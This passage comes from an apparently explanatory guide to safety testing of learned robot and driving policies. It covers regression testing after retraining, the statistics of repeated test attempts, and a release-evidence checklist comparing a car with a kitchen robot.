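2. Vary the speeds, positions and the person's next move.
3. Train on some of the variations, mixed with ordinary interactions.
4. Keep other encounters of the same kind for testing only.
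5. Repeat all the earlier tests with the new policy.

The last step takes the most time, but it is necessary because the same network controls the robot in every situation. Training it to brake sooner for creeping cars may also make it brake for cars waiting normally in driveways. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions like the one in which a motorcycle hit a Zoox.

A new policy can fail fewer scenarios in total than the old one but still fail some that the old one passed. Suppose the old policy fails 60 scenarios and the new one fails 40. Of those 40, 15 may be scenarios that the old policy passed. The team should replay identical scenarios with both versions and examine every new failure, even if the total has fallen.

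Repeated attempts also make a clean test record weaker evidence. A policy whose failure rate is exactly at the 95% limit has a 5% chance of recording no failures. If a team tries 20 such policies on independent sets of tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team can use the old tests to choose a candidate, but it should base the final claim on new ones. Regulators are still discussing how to treat retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has collected views from governments and industry on unknown scenarios and retraining in end-to-end driving systems, and found broad agreement that Regulation 185 can generally apply to these systems.

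### Release checklist

The approver should be able to find each of these items in the safety case, with the date and the software version.

| Evidence | Car | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about people | Limits on other drivers' braking, steering and reaction time, with their sources | What the partner may want, where she may reach, and how fast she may move |
| Held-out partners | Results with IDM, replayed and learned traffic | Results with clones from other recordings, policies from other training runs, and real people |
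| Unexpected behaviour | Cut-ins over a range of gaps and speeds, including drivers who then brake; cars that creep out and stop | A partner who stops, leaves, takes the robot's object, or changes her mind |
| Search for failures | Avoidable crashes found by adversarial drivers, and the repairs | Avoidable failures found by adversarial partners, and the repairs |
| Sample size | Upper limits for each kind of traffic, with the number of independent scenes | Upper limits for each kind of partner, with the number of different people |
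| Physical limits | Braking strong enough for the cut-ins it must avoid | Stopping distance and contact force for every object it may carry, including knives and hot pans |
| Useful work | Share of trips completed, and how hard other drivers had to brake | Share of tasks completed, and how often it got in the way |
| Fallback | Slowing down with another car close behind | Backing away while holding something hot, with a second person nearby |
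| After release | Incident reports, near misses, and a written rule for pausing the fleet | Contacts, near misses, partner complaints, and a written rule for switching it off |
| Updates | All earlier tests repeated, new failures explained, and fresh tests for the final version | The same, and a new trial with people if the robot's movements have changed |
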